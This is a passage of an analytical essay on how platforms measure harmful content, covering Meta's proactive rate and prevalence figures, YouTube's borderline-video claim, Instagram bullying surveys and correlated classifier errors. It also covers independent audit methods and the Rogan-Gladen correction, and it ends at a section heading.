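Meta's proactive rate is the share of the content it acted on that it found before any user reported it. The rate is often very high. The Tribune's *Meta acted on 5.3 mn pieces of child exploitation content* (2026) gives a global rate of over 97% for child exploitation content in the first half of 2026. Meta told the UK Parliament that it acted on 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and that its systems found 99.9% of them before anyone reported them.

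Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) describes a calculation that amounts to

proactive rate = P ÷ (P + R)

where P is the number of items Meta found first and R is the number it acted on after a user's report. Harmful posts that nobody found or reported aren't in the formula. Suppose Meta acts on 970 posts it found first and 30 that users reported. (The numbers are invented.) The rate is 97% whether 100 or 100,000 other harmful posts are still up. If users then stop reporting 20 of those 30 posts, and Meta doesn't find them itself, the rate rises to 99% because more harmful posts stayed up.

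The two quantities can be far apart, as they are for fake accounts. Social Media Today's *Meta Outlines Latest Data on Content Removals and Fake Accounts* reports Meta's estimate that around 4% of its more than 3 billion monthly users are fake, which is over 120 million accounts. Meta itself found 99.9% of the accounts it disabled. Both figures can be right because the 4% is estimated by labelling a sample of active users, while the 99.9% covers only disabled accounts.

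When Facebook first published enforcement data, Schultz, in *Hard Questions*, called improving the proactive rate critical because it directly reduced the effect of bad content on users. By 2021, the proactive rate for hate speech was over 97%, but Meta acknowledged in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing." It called prevalence its most important metric.

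The proactive rate can also change without any change in detection. In Meta's example, spammers share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. If Meta recognises the link before anyone reports it, the rate goes up during the attack and down afterwards. Changes in counting rules also affect the rate. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* (2024) records that until 2023 Meta treated every comment under a reported post as reported too. When it stopped, the proactive rate rose for several kinds of violation.

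A falling proactive rate is just as hard to interpret. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company began relying more on users to report less severe violations in January 2025. Social Media Today found that the proactive rate for bullying had dropped by 20% over three quarters, and concluded that more users were seeing harmful posts. That may be true, but relying more on user reports lowers the proactive rate even if the company removes the same posts at the same speed.

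Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes an opinion from the accounting firm EY that Meta's enforcement figures for late 2021 were fairly stated under specified criteria. Such an opinion can establish that a company followed its own formula, but it can't account for the missed posts that the formula leaves out.

Recall, the share of all harmful content that the platform acted on, shows how much moderation misses. Wei and colleagues explain that analysts can calculate recall by comparing takedowns with prevalence, and speculate that large companies do this internally.

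### Prevalence and the change of labeller

Prevalence can include missed posts because Meta samples views whether or not anyone had flagged the content. Meta has said that people see some kinds of content more because nobody detected or reported it than because removal was slow. The sample covers only the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, and it leaves out private messages. For very rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta may find too few examples to estimate prevalence, in which case it publishes only an upper limit.

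The table gives the main recent changes, taken from Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| Prevalence | Earlier | Later | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.19–0.20% (Q3 2025) | 0.15–0.16% (Q4 2025) | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Nudity and sexual activity, Instagram | 0.06–0.07% (Q3 2025) | 0.09–0.11% (Q4 2025) | Better reviewer training and workflows |
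| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% (Q4 2025) | 0.07–0.08% (Q2 2026) | Language models closing gaps in enforcement |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% (Q4 2025) | 0.20–0.21% (Q2 2026) | Real-world events |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% (Q4 2025) | 0.14–0.15% (Q2 2026) | Real-world events |

Meta says the increase in the second row was only apparent, because changes in training and workflow affected how reviewers labelled the sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the same explanation for most of that quarter's increases, including one for bullying on Facebook. If the training made reviewers more accurate, the earlier figures were too low. Labelling errors can therefore be as large as the changes a company wants to report.

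Until the end of 2025, people did the labelling. In March 2026 Meta announced that it was also using AI to help measure prevalence, and that its next reports would reflect this. The next report credits language models in enforcement with reducing nudity on Facebook. Neither its overview nor the accompanying announcement, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H2 2026* (2026), explains what the AI tools do in measurement.

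If the models only help choose which views to sample, they create no double use. If they label the sample, whether they create one depends largely on how closely they are related to the models that enforce the rules. A nude image that the enforcement model misses will stay in the feed, and a similar model labelling the sample will probably miss it too. Facebook's figure fell by 29%, from about 0.105% to 0.075%. A new labeller that recognised only 71% of what the reviewers used to recognise would produce the same fall with no change in the feed. The change in reviewer training moved Instagram's nudity figure by 0.035 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.03-point fall on Facebook.

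There is some evidence against that reading. Prevalence stayed about the same in most areas and rose for violent content on both platforms, so a new labeller didn't lower every figure. Meta has also said that its experts remain in charge of measuring performance, but they could be supervising a model that does the labelling. MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026) reports that Meta is also speeding up a plan to send more requests for human review to language models by the end of the year. If Meta had people label part of the same sample and published both results, readers could tell how much of the fall was real.

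### Fewer removals and steady prevalence

The January 2025 policy change led to a dispute over hate speech in which both sides' numbers may have been accurate. Information Age's *Meta, TikTok grilled at Antisemitism Royal Commission* reports figures presented to an Australian inquiry. Facebook acted on about 5.8 million hateful items in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a fall of 79%. On Instagram the number fell from 7.4 million to 2 million. Benjamin Good, Meta's global director of core policy, said he didn't know whether the switch to relying on user reports was the only cause.

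The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted a sharp rise in threats and abuse aimed at American lawmakers. Meta replied, according to The Star's *Watchdog* (2026), that the prevalence of hateful conduct hadn't increased during 2025.

One possible explanation is that the definition of hateful content changed. Mark Zuckerberg had said that Meta would drop some restrictions on topics such as immigration and gender. A post that reviewers would have labelled hateful in 2024 might no longer break the policy, so it would stay in the feed but not count towards prevalence. Removal figures also count posts, while prevalence is based on views, so Meta could stop removing millions of posts that hardly anyone saw without much effect on prevalence. Abuse of politicians can also rise steeply and still be a tiny share of what people view.

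None of these explanations involves double use, since people labelled the samples that year. But their labels weren't necessarily right. The inquiry heard of at least four antisemitic posts that Meta first judged to be within its rules and removed only after somebody asked for a second review.

### YouTube's 70% fall

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules, and fewer videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. That December, it reported in *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (2019) that the time people in the United States spent watching such videos when YouTube recommended them from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by 70% on average.

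YouTube used outside evaluators' ratings both to decide which videos were borderline and to train the models that found such videos and limited their spread. The evaluators rated videos against published guidelines, with up to nine opinions per video, and YouTube trained the models on their consensus.

That alone isn't double use, but the post didn't explain how YouTube identified borderline videos when it added up the watch time. If evaluators rated a fresh random sample of what people had watched, the 70% figure is an estimate based on their ratings. If YouTube used the models' output, which would have been the easiest way to cover a whole country's viewing, any video the models missed kept its recommendations and was also left out of the total. For example, if the models flagged 80% of borderline viewing and that part fell by 70% while the rest stayed the same, the true fall would be 56%.

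Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid checked the claim from outside YouTube in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020). They trained their own classifier to recognise conspiracy videos and applied it to about eight million recommendations, collected over 15 months from the "watch next" lists of more than a thousand popular news and information channels. The share of conspiracy videos fell from April 2019 to a low in early June, and the researchers considered YouTube's announced reductions roughly consistent with their results. But the share then rose, and by early 2020 it was only 40% below its level when YouTube first announced the measures.

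The first part of this is good evidence that the fall was real, because the outside classifier had no part in YouTube's ranking. The rebound is harder to interpret. New videos may have been getting past YouTube's models, in which case a figure calculated from those models would have missed the rebound. But the two measurements also covered different things. YouTube's figure was for the time real viewers spent watching a category wider than conspiracy theories, whereas Faddoul and colleagues counted recommendations made without a logged-in user's viewing history.

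The outside classifier's false alarms also make a fall look smaller, because they remain when YouTube demotes real conspiracy videos. If 20 of every 100 flagged videos were false alarms and YouTube didn't demote them, a true fall of 70% would appear as 56%. The study therefore can't establish whether YouTube's 70% figure was too high, though it suggests that part of the improvement didn't last.

### Bullying on Instagram by views and by survey

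Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) put the prevalence of bullying and harassment in the third quarter of 2021 at 0.05–0.06% of views on Instagram and 0.14–0.15% on Facebook. That year Instagram also ran an internal survey, the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, which asked users about bad experiences in the previous seven days. Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director who had returned to Instagram as a consultant, told a US Senate subcommittee about the survey in November 2023.

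In a federal lawsuit, parts of which became public later that month, 33 US states compared the two results. In the survey, 28.3% of respondents had witnessed bullying on Instagram in the past week and 8.1% had been bullied there. The states argued that Meta's published figure made such experiences seem very rare.

The survey's first percentage is about 500 times the prevalence, but one is a share of people over a week and the other a share of views. Suppose 0.055% of views are of bullying and everyone has the same chance of coming across it. A person who sees n items in a week will then see at least one case of bullying with probability

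1 − (1 − 0.00055)ⁿ

This reaches 28.3% at about 605 items a week, or 86 a day, and 67% at 2,000 items a week. In practice, some people see a lot of bullying and others see none, which lowers the share who see any. Even so, the difference in units could explain the whole gap in witnessed bullying.

It can't account for the 8.1% in the same way, because that figure measures being targeted rather than viewing content. A cruel comment that only three people see barely affects prevalence, but one of the three may be the person it is about. Bullying is also likely in private messages, which Meta's prevalence figure excludes.

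The definitions also differ. Survey respondents decided for themselves what counted as bullying, while Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* explains that prevalence covers only cases that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context. Prevalence would therefore omit a remark that is cruel only because of something that happened between two classmates, though its target might well mention it in a survey. Conversely, Meta's 2021 post says that derogatory sexual terms break its bullying policy whatever the intent, so a joke between close friends can count towards prevalence even if neither would call it bullying. Survey respondents can also misremember the week they are asked about, and people with bad experiences may be more willing to respond.

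Classifier error probably explains little of the gap. A bullying post that the classifier misses stays in the feed, where users see it and reviewers can label it if it enters the sample, so it raises both figures. The error would make the figures differ only if the classifier also did the labelling, which it didn't in 2021. Reviewers' mistakes are more likely to have contributed. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that bullying prevalence on Facebook was only 0.06–0.07% by the end of 2024 and 0.07–0.08% in early 2025. The increase that Meta reported later in 2025 came largely from better training for reviewers, which suggests they had been missing some cases.

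Meta replied to Béjar that prevalence and surveys of users' perceptions measure different things, that they don't conflict, and that it acts on both. This is correct as a point about measurement, but it doesn't address the states' complaint that Meta published the small number and kept the large one internal. Meta could have avoided some of the confusion by publishing weekly user reach alongside prevalence.

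### Meta's system against scraping

Double use is easier to establish when engineers publish both what a system optimises and how they tested it. *Predictive Response Optimization* (Wilson, Goh and colleagues, 2025) describes both for PRO, a system Meta built to stop scraping, the automated copying of users' data. Existing classifiers first pick out accounts that look automated. PRO then chooses a response to each one, such as showing a puzzle that is hard for bots, forcing a new login, disabling the account for a while or doing nothing. For every option, it predicts how much abuse will follow, how much activity will be lost and how many complaints will result, then picks the option with the best weighted total.

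The measure of abuse is "weighted scraping requests." Security analysts write rules that identify requests as scraping, and automation adds more rules. For example, one rule flags requests from a common programming tool to a particular part of the site. Each request that matches a rule counts in proportion to how much identifiable user information it obtained.

In 2023, Wilson and colleagues tested PRO on Instagram by randomly assigning about 1.09 million suspicious accounts to either PRO or an older set of handwritten instructions. Over 14 days, accounts under PRO averaged 6,830 weighted scraping requests, 59% fewer than the 16,700 under the old instructions. On Facebook, the reduction was 4.5%, from 3,540 to 3,380. Wilson and colleagues attribute the larger reduction on Instagram mainly to its cruder old instructions, which disabled every account above a certain score, and to the extra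 work they had put into PRO there.

PRO was therefore trained to reduce the same number that the experiment reported. That number falls when a scraper gives up, but also when a scraper switches to a tool the rules don't recognise. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because PRO may be better than the old instructions at finding actions that make scrapers switch. The other two metrics, days active and bug reports, measure whether PRO annoys ordinary users and can't reveal unrecognised scraping.

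Meta later added a warning notice that suspicious accounts had to acknowledge. PRO chose it 13% of the time at first but only 4% within about a month, because some scrapers had learned to get past the notice and resumed scraping almost immediately. PRO could detect this and respond because their requests still matched the rules. If the scrapers had disguised their requests instead, the notice would have appeared to work.

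Disguise probably doesn't explain all of the 59% fall, particularly since some of the actions lock accounts out. The 4.5% fall on Facebook is less certain, because a fairly small shift to unrecognised tools could produce it. David Freeman, whose principle is that a metric can serve measurement or detection but not both, co-wrote the paper. The design partly follows his advice, since classifiers select the accounts and separate rules measure the abuse. But once PRO starts optimising the rules' count, that count is no longer a separate check.

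PRO uses rules where a feed would use a harm classifier, and its results concern automated requests, so they aren't evidence about harmful posts. But the method could be extended to them. Wilson and colleagues say it works for any measurable abuse, and one of the possible responses they list for content moderation is moving a post down the feed. If the measure of abuse were a classifier's count of harmful views, and Meta reported that count as the result, it would be using one classifier both to train the feed's ranking and to audit its harms.

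## Checking the score against an independent measure

To find out how much a harm score exaggerates an improvement, an auditor has to measure the same feed in a second way. The second measure is independent if its errors are unrelated to those of the classifier that ranks the feed. This doesn't depend on who owns the measure, because a rival company's model can make the same mistakes as the platform's classifier, and the platform's own reviewers may make different ones.

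### How shared errors hide the gap

In the model used earlier, a post's score is its harm plus an error, and harm accounts for 60% of the variance in scores. Suppose a second, equally accurate classifier scores the same posts. When ranking lowers the first classifier's average score by 1.0, the second classifier's average falls by

0.6 + 0.4r

where r is the correlation between the two classifiers' errors. If the errors are unrelated, r is 0 and the second average falls by 0.6, the same as true harm. If r is 0.5, it falls by 0.8, and the auditor sees only half of the exaggeration. If r is 1, it falls by 1.0 and the auditor sees none.

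An independent measure doesn't have to be accurate. If its errors are large but unrelated to the first classifier's, its average still falls by 0.6, although the auditor needs more views to detect the fall.

Classifiers can share errors because they were trained on the same labels, started from the same base model or follow the same rubric (the instructions that define what counts as harmful). Shared labels are a particular problem when the platform has trained its ranking on the score. In the earlier example, post features predicted 0.2 of the variance due to harm and 0.3 of the variance due to error, so true harm fell by 0.4 for each measured fall of 1.0. Suppose a second classifier shares all the predictable errors, such as missing a slur that reviewers never recognised, but none of the random ones. The two classifiers' errors then correlate at 0.75, but the second classifier's average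 score still falls by the full 1.0, because the ranking exploits only the errors that both classifiers make.

A shared rubric can also link a classifier's errors across posts within a single labelling run. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found no detectable link between one language model's errors on different multiple-choice questions when it answered them independently. A link appeared when the questions shared a random seed or worked examples in the prompt. If this also holds for moderation, labelling more posts with the same prompt won't average out the errors that the prompt causes.

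Counting flags instead of averaging scores requires a correction for the classifier's error rates, even when the classifier is independent. In the earlier example of a million views, removing flagged posts cut true prevalence from 2% to 0.41%, a fall of 79%. A second classifier with the same error rates but unrelated mistakes would flag 2.58% of views before the removal and 1.32% after, a fall of only 49%, because the posts itflags by mistake are mostly still in the feed. The standard correction for error rates, which failed for the ranking classifier, works here and gives 0.41%.

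Calibrated scores gave the right answer for the ranking classifier, but now they give 1.23%. They are still based on 62% of the views flagged by the second classifier being harmful, although only 25% are after the removal. If the second classifier misses the same 4,000 harmful views as the first, even the corrected figure is about zero.

### Why agreement between models isn't enough

Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024), in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, scored five million American political tweets with three toxicity models. Perspective's scores correlated at 0.85 with those of Detoxify, an open-source package, and at 0.72 with those of OpenAI's Moderation API.

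These figures don't show whether the models share errors. Two classifiers' scores would correlate at 0.85 if harm accounted for 85% of the variance in each and their errors were unrelated. The second classifier would then be an excellent check on the first. The scores would also correlate at 0.85 if harm accounted for 60% of the variance in each and their errors correlated at about 0.63, but then the second classifier would miss most of the gap.

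To tell these cases apart, an auditor needs people to rate a sample of posts. The auditor subtracts those ratings from each model's scores to get its errors, then correlates the errors between models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this with 20 language models that rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors correlated at about 0.65. With that correlation, a second classifier in the harm model would show a fall of 0.86 where the true fall was 0.6.

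The human ratings also contain errors. The auditor subtracts the same mistaken rating from both scores, which makes the classifiers' errors look more correlated than they are. If the ratings have a quarter as much error variance as each classifier, unrelated classifier errors will appear to correlate at 0.2. Having several people rate each post reduces this problem.

Kim and colleagues also studied multiple-choice tests, where the correct answers aren't in dispute. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues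 knew of no public link between them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that rival models make similar mistakes partly because their developers train them on much of the same web text and tune them on similar human feedback.

Adding more models may not help much. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) describes a system for moderating Korean hate speech that accepts the verdict of three language models whenever they agree. In a test, they agreed on 143 samples and were wrong about 31 of them, or 22%. If their errors had been unrelated, each model would have had to be wrong about 39% of the time for them to be wrong this often when they agreed. The mistakes were related to how much the human annotators disagreed, so some posts may be hard for everybody.

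### Classifier error and disagreement about harm

A second measure can also differ from the first because it defines harm differently. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) had 17,280 people in the United States rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, aiming for five raters per comment. They counted a comment as toxic if its median rating was at least "moderately toxic". Only 51% of the comments that Perspective scored 0.9 or higher were toxic by that definition, though a table caption in the paper gives 45%. Across all comments, Perspective's scores and people's ratings correlated at only 0.39, but the researchers had deliberately included many comments that people were likely to disagree about.

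Some of the mismatch was plainly classifier error that no sensible definition of toxicity would justify. Perspective gave a score of 0.83 to a compliment containing a swear word, although every rater found the compliment harmless. It gave a phrase containing a swear word 0.93 with normal spacing and 0.21 with the spaces removed.

But the raters disagreed with one another in some respect on 85% of the comments. Holding other factors constant, the odds of calling a comment toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others. If five raters split three to two, any label will contradict at least two of them. So even a classifier that always matched the majority's view could look inaccurate to many users.

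An auditor can separate the two explanations by adding labels based on the written policy. If measured harm falls less under those labels than under the ranking score, the classifier's errors are a likely cause. If both measures fall together while users report as much harm as before, users probably mean something different by harm, or the policy omits something they care about. *To Jev or Not?* (2026), a study of fast models for hate-speech decisions, recommends labelling the same texts under several definitions, with a separate label for each criterion.

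This distinction also matters for correlated errors. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models on HateCheck's test sentences. All four misjudged the same sentence 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. But these shared errors were concentrated in abuse aimed at individuals, which the models tended to count as hate speech and HateCheck's definition excludes. A platform whose policy covers such abuse might consider the models right.

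### Candidate measures by independence and cost

The table lists the measures roughly from least to most independent. The order is a judgement, and a careless version of any measure could be less independent than its position suggests.

| Measure | Errors it is likely to share with the ranking classifier | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained version of the classifier | Nearly all the errors that come from its labels | Very low |
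| Another vendor's model | Those from similar labels, training text or definitions | Low |
| Language model working from the written policy | Those common to language models, or caused by a shared rubric | Low |
| Trained labellers | Those in the classifier's training labels, if the same people made them | High |
| User surveys | Few, but users apply their own definitions | Medium |
| Outside test accounts, with separate labelling | Only those of the labeller | High |
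| Donated feeds, with separate labelling | Only those of the labeller | Highest |

A retrained model is inexpensive but can become less independent over time. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that revising an evaluator using outputs it helped select can reinforce its blind spots.

Models from different vendors make some of the same mistakes. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), which tested commercial moderation services, found that words such as "gay" and "disabled" were among those that most often led the services to flag harmless text. But Perspective correctly passed some examples of reclaimed slurs and counter-speech that all the other services flagged. An auditor could therefore use one vendor's model to check another's on some kinds of post but not others.

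Researchers outside a platform can use a language model to look for what moderation missed. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* (2026) applied one to messages still visible after Twitch's automatic and human moderation. The model agreed with human labels about as well as people agreed with each other, but average agreement can hide cases where a model does poorly. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that detection models' performance varied substantially between languages, and that some of the tweets with the highest hate scores only quoted or mentioned hate. An auditor therefore needs to check the model separately for each language and type of post.

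Human labels can be inexpensive if the auditor can use crowdworkers. Kumar and colleagues paid $1 for rating 20 comments, so five ratings of one comment cost 25 cents. Specialists trained on a long policy cost more. They provide a better check if they didn't also label the classifier's training data.

Outside researchers can check which posts people see without relying on the platform's own log. They can create test accounts and record what the platform shows them, or use donated feeds, which are volunteers' records of what they saw. But somebody still has to judge the posts, and if the researchers use a classifier that shares the platform's errors, the check won't reveal those errors. Test accounts may also behave unlike real users, and people who donate their feeds may not be typical.

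An outside measure also has to be available long enough to show a trend. Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and Jigsaw won't offer direct help with moving to another service. Before then, researchers with a long series of Perspective scores could score one set of posts with both Perspective and its replacement. Without that overlap, they won't be able to tell whether a change in scores came from the feed or from the switch in tools.

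### Four tests and what they can miss

The most direct test is to demote high-scoring posts more strongly for some random groups of users than for others, and compare the classifier's score for each group's feed with the independent measure. In the normal model, the gap between the two widens steadily as demotion gets stronger. If harm can't fall below zero, the independent measure may instead level off or start to rise while the score keeps falling.

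This comparison needs both measures in the same units. On the tweets that Habibi and colleagues studied, Perspective's average score was 0.19 and Detoxify's was 0.11, so a fall of 0.05 can't represent the same change in toxicity on both. Human labels can put the two on a common scale. The comparison will still miss any errors that the two measures share, and it can't show what would happen at strengths the platform didn't try.

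A second test is to check whether scores cluster just below the removal threshold. If a platform removes posts that score 0.90 or more, an unusual number of views at 0.88 and 0.89 suggests that somebody is adjusting posts to avoid removal. A sharp drop in views at 0.90 is not enough evidence, because removal itself causes one. The evidence is stronger if the cluster moves to just below 0.85 after the platform lowers the threshold to 0.85. The test can't be used where demotion increases smoothly with the score, because there is no threshold, and it doesn't detect harmful posts that score far below the threshold.

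The third test is to rank without the classifier for a random group of users, then have judges label a sample of views from this group and from everyone else. If the classifier catches 80% of harmful views in the group ranked without it but far fewer in the ordinary feed, using it in ranking has made it less accurate on that feed. The difference in labeled harm between the two groups is also a fair estimate of how much using the classifier in ranking reduces harm.

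This test is limited because creators write for the whole platform, so users in the withheld group will still see posts adapted to the classifier. If the platform trained its ranking model on the harm scores, it also has to give the group a model trained without them. The test would also expose users to more harm. In the million-view example, a group without removal would have 20,000 harmful views instead of 4,000. A platform could reduce the harm by keeping the group small and still removing the most dangerous material.

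The last test uses paraphrases and needs few human labels. An auditor takes posts that people have seen, rewrites each one without changing its meaning, and scores the rewrites with the ranking classifier. Each rewrite is as harmful as its original, but the classifier makes a somewhat different error on it, so scoring the rewrites works like using a second classifier. If the feed favours posts that happened to score too low, their rewrites will score higher on average. In the model, if the errors on originals and rewrites correlate at 0.5, ranking lowers the feed's average score by 1.0 but the average score of its rewrites by only 0.8. Rewriting can itself make text milder, so the auditor should also rewrite a random sample of posts from before ranking and subtract any change in their average score.

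Paraphrases can't expose an error that affects every version of a post. To look for such errors, an auditor can change a detail that shouldn't affect the verdict. Wang and Song took 421 sentence templates and changed only the group each mentioned. Among the hateful templates, this changed the verdict in 10.5% of cases for one model, Hy4 Preview, and in 6.2%, 2.2% and 0.9% for the other three. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. Its explanations often described a statement about women as expressing personal dislike or targeting an individual. Adding a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap.

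Overall accuracy would have hidden this weakness, because all four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) above 95%. If a platform ranked its feed with such a model, misogynistic posts would be more likely to keep their reach, and an audit with a similar model could also miss them. But probing shows only that a classifier has a weakness, so the auditor has to look at the feed itself to find out whether the ranking exploits it.

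### Cross-evaluation

Research on rewriting toxic text often uses a classifier both to produce rewrites and to judge them. In *Mitigating Text Toxicity with Counterfactual Generation*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2024) explain that when no correct rewrite is available for comparison, researchers use a toxicity classifier to judge whether a rewrite has worked. Their own method also uses the classifier to choose which words to change. They also had people evaluate the results, which provides a check from outside the classifier.

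Cross-evaluation avoids this by using two evaluators and testing each system with the one not used to train it. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, did this with four language models acting as agents, which carried out tasks using simulated tools. Two other models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, rated the safety and helpfulness of the agents' actions. Plaut trained one set of agents on each evaluator's ratings, then tested that set on new tasks with the other evaluator. On average, 84% of the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness. Cross-evaluation makes it unlikely that a quirk of one evaluator explains this result.

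A platform with two classifiers could rank half of its users' feeds with each, then audit each half with the other classifier. Scoring both halves with both classifiers would also show how much larger the fall looks when measured with the classifier that did the ranking. In the harm model this difference is 0.4(1 − r), so the exaggeration is at least this large as long as the classifiers' errors aren't negatively correlated.

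Cross-evaluation can't remove errors that the evaluators share. Plaut's two evaluators came from different companies but used the same safety prompt, which included a list of possible risks for each task. If a risk was missing from the list, both evaluators could miss it.

### How a check wears out

An independent measure stops being independent when a platform keeps making decisions with it. Suppose a platform has two classifiers with unrelated errors and starts ranking on the average of their scores. Some of the errors cancel out, so true harm falls by 0.75 for each measured fall of 1.0, instead of by 0.6. The ranking is better, but both classifiers show a fall of 1.0, so comparing them doesn't expose the remaining gap between measured and true harm. Something similar can happen more slowly if a team never ranks on the second classifier but keeps only the settings that do well on it.

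Reusing the same labelled posts also makes them a less reliable check. A team that picks the best-scoring settings tends to pick ones that happen to suit those posts, which is the optimizer's curse described earlier, and the problem gets worse when the team designs its next settings around the earlier results. In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout", a test set that a team can query many times because differential privacy limits how much each result reveals about any single item.

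*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter method called REUSE. Under REUSE, the developer learns only whether a change has passed, not its score. The method also divides a fixed allowance for error among all the tests that could occur, including those that would have followed from different earlier decisions. If the sample is representative and nothing else about it leaks, the chance of accepting even one change that is not a real improvement stays within the allowance.

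Sun and colleagues tested this on software that predicts the type of forest on a plot of land. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes, and they used a rule to decide whether to accept one, based on the same 2,000 examples each time. They then checked every accepted change on 50,000 other examples. The table shows results from 30 runs per rule.

| Rule for accepting a change | Accepted per run | False improvements, all runs | True gain (percentage points) | Overstatement of gain (points) |
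|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search that keeps the best candidates | 14.3 | 89 | 6.72 | 0.47 |
| Best candidate, if it beats the current version | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary significance test at 5% | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 | 0.31 |
| 5% divided equally among all possible tests | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 | 0.21 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 | 0.05 |

With the worst rule, 20.7% of accepted changes weren't real improvements. REUSE accepted no such changes and ended with almost the same gain as the best rule. But an ordinary significance test also rejected most of them, and even the worst rule overstated its total gain by less than half a point. In this experiment, reusing the examples did less damage than accepting changes without any test.

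REUSE requires stronger evidence as testing continues. If a platform compared five demotion settings per round with a total error allowance of 5%, each setting's allowance would be 0.25% in the first round and about 4 in 10 billion by the tenth, after three accepted changes. The smallest improvement the platform could reliably detect would grow only to about 1.8 times its original size.

The guarantee covers only error due to chance in which examples were chosen. If the labels share the ranking classifier's errors, REUSE can approve a change that improves the feed's safety score without making the feed safer.

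## Estimating harm from labelled samples

Most of the checks in the previous section need somebody to label views afresh, which costs money, so auditors have looked for ways to estimate harm from a few labels or from old ones. Some methods correct the classifier's count, while others use the classifier only to decide what to label.

### Correcting the classifier's count

The standard correction is the Rogan-Gladen formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. A classifier flags some harmful views correctly and some harmless views by mistake, so the share of views it flags is

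measured = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

where p is true prevalence, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. Solving for p gives the formula:

p = (measured + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

In the million-view example, the classifier had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, and it flagged 2.58% of views. The formula gives 0.0158 ÷ 0.79, or 2%, which is correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction when a language model grades another model's answers, with both error rates estimated from a labelled calibration set.

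After removal, the formula gives −0.01 ÷ 0.79, the impossible −1.3% mentioned earlier, because the error rates are out of date. Updating them doesn't help, because the formula then becomes 0 ÷ 0 and any prevalence would fit. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula needs a classifier that flags harmful items more often than harmless ones. This classifier now flags neither.

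*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes the same problem in an automated check on a coffee brand's ordering assistant. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The check responded only to crashes and a few hard rules, and ignored a language model's quality scores. Zhang and colleagues conclude that when a check flags no defects, no correction can recover the true rate from its count.

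Some analysts replace negative results with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when it uses the formula to estimate how often peer reviewers make similar comments. This is reasonable if the result is negative by chance. On a filtered feed, though, replacing −1.3% with 0% would make the corrected estimate seem to confirm the platform's own figure.

With demotion the failure is harder to notice. Suppose the platform halves the views of flagged posts instead of removing them.

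| | True prevalence | Share flagged | Rogan-Gladen with the old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before demotion | 2.00% | 2.58% | 2.00% |
| After demotion | 1.22% | 1.31% | 0.39% |
| Fall | 39% | 49% | 81% |

Here the corrected figure is much further from the truth than the raw count. The formula still subtracts false alarms at the old rate of 1% of harmless views, but demotion has halved that rate. It also assumes the classifier catches 80% of harmful views, when it now catches 67%.

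The formula's denominator, Se + Sp − 1, is called Youden's J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that errors from outdated rates grow in proportion to 1 ÷ J, so they are larger for weak classifiers. One simulation compared two AI models using a single set of error rates, although J was 0.3 for one and 0.6 for the other. The corrected comparison was more biased than the uncorrected one. In a test on real biology questions, sharing the rates made the better model look worse, and the confidence interval excluded the true value. An A/B test of a ranking change carries the same risk because the change itself alters J, which falls from 0.79 to 0.66 in the demotion example.

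### Carrying a calibration over to a new feed

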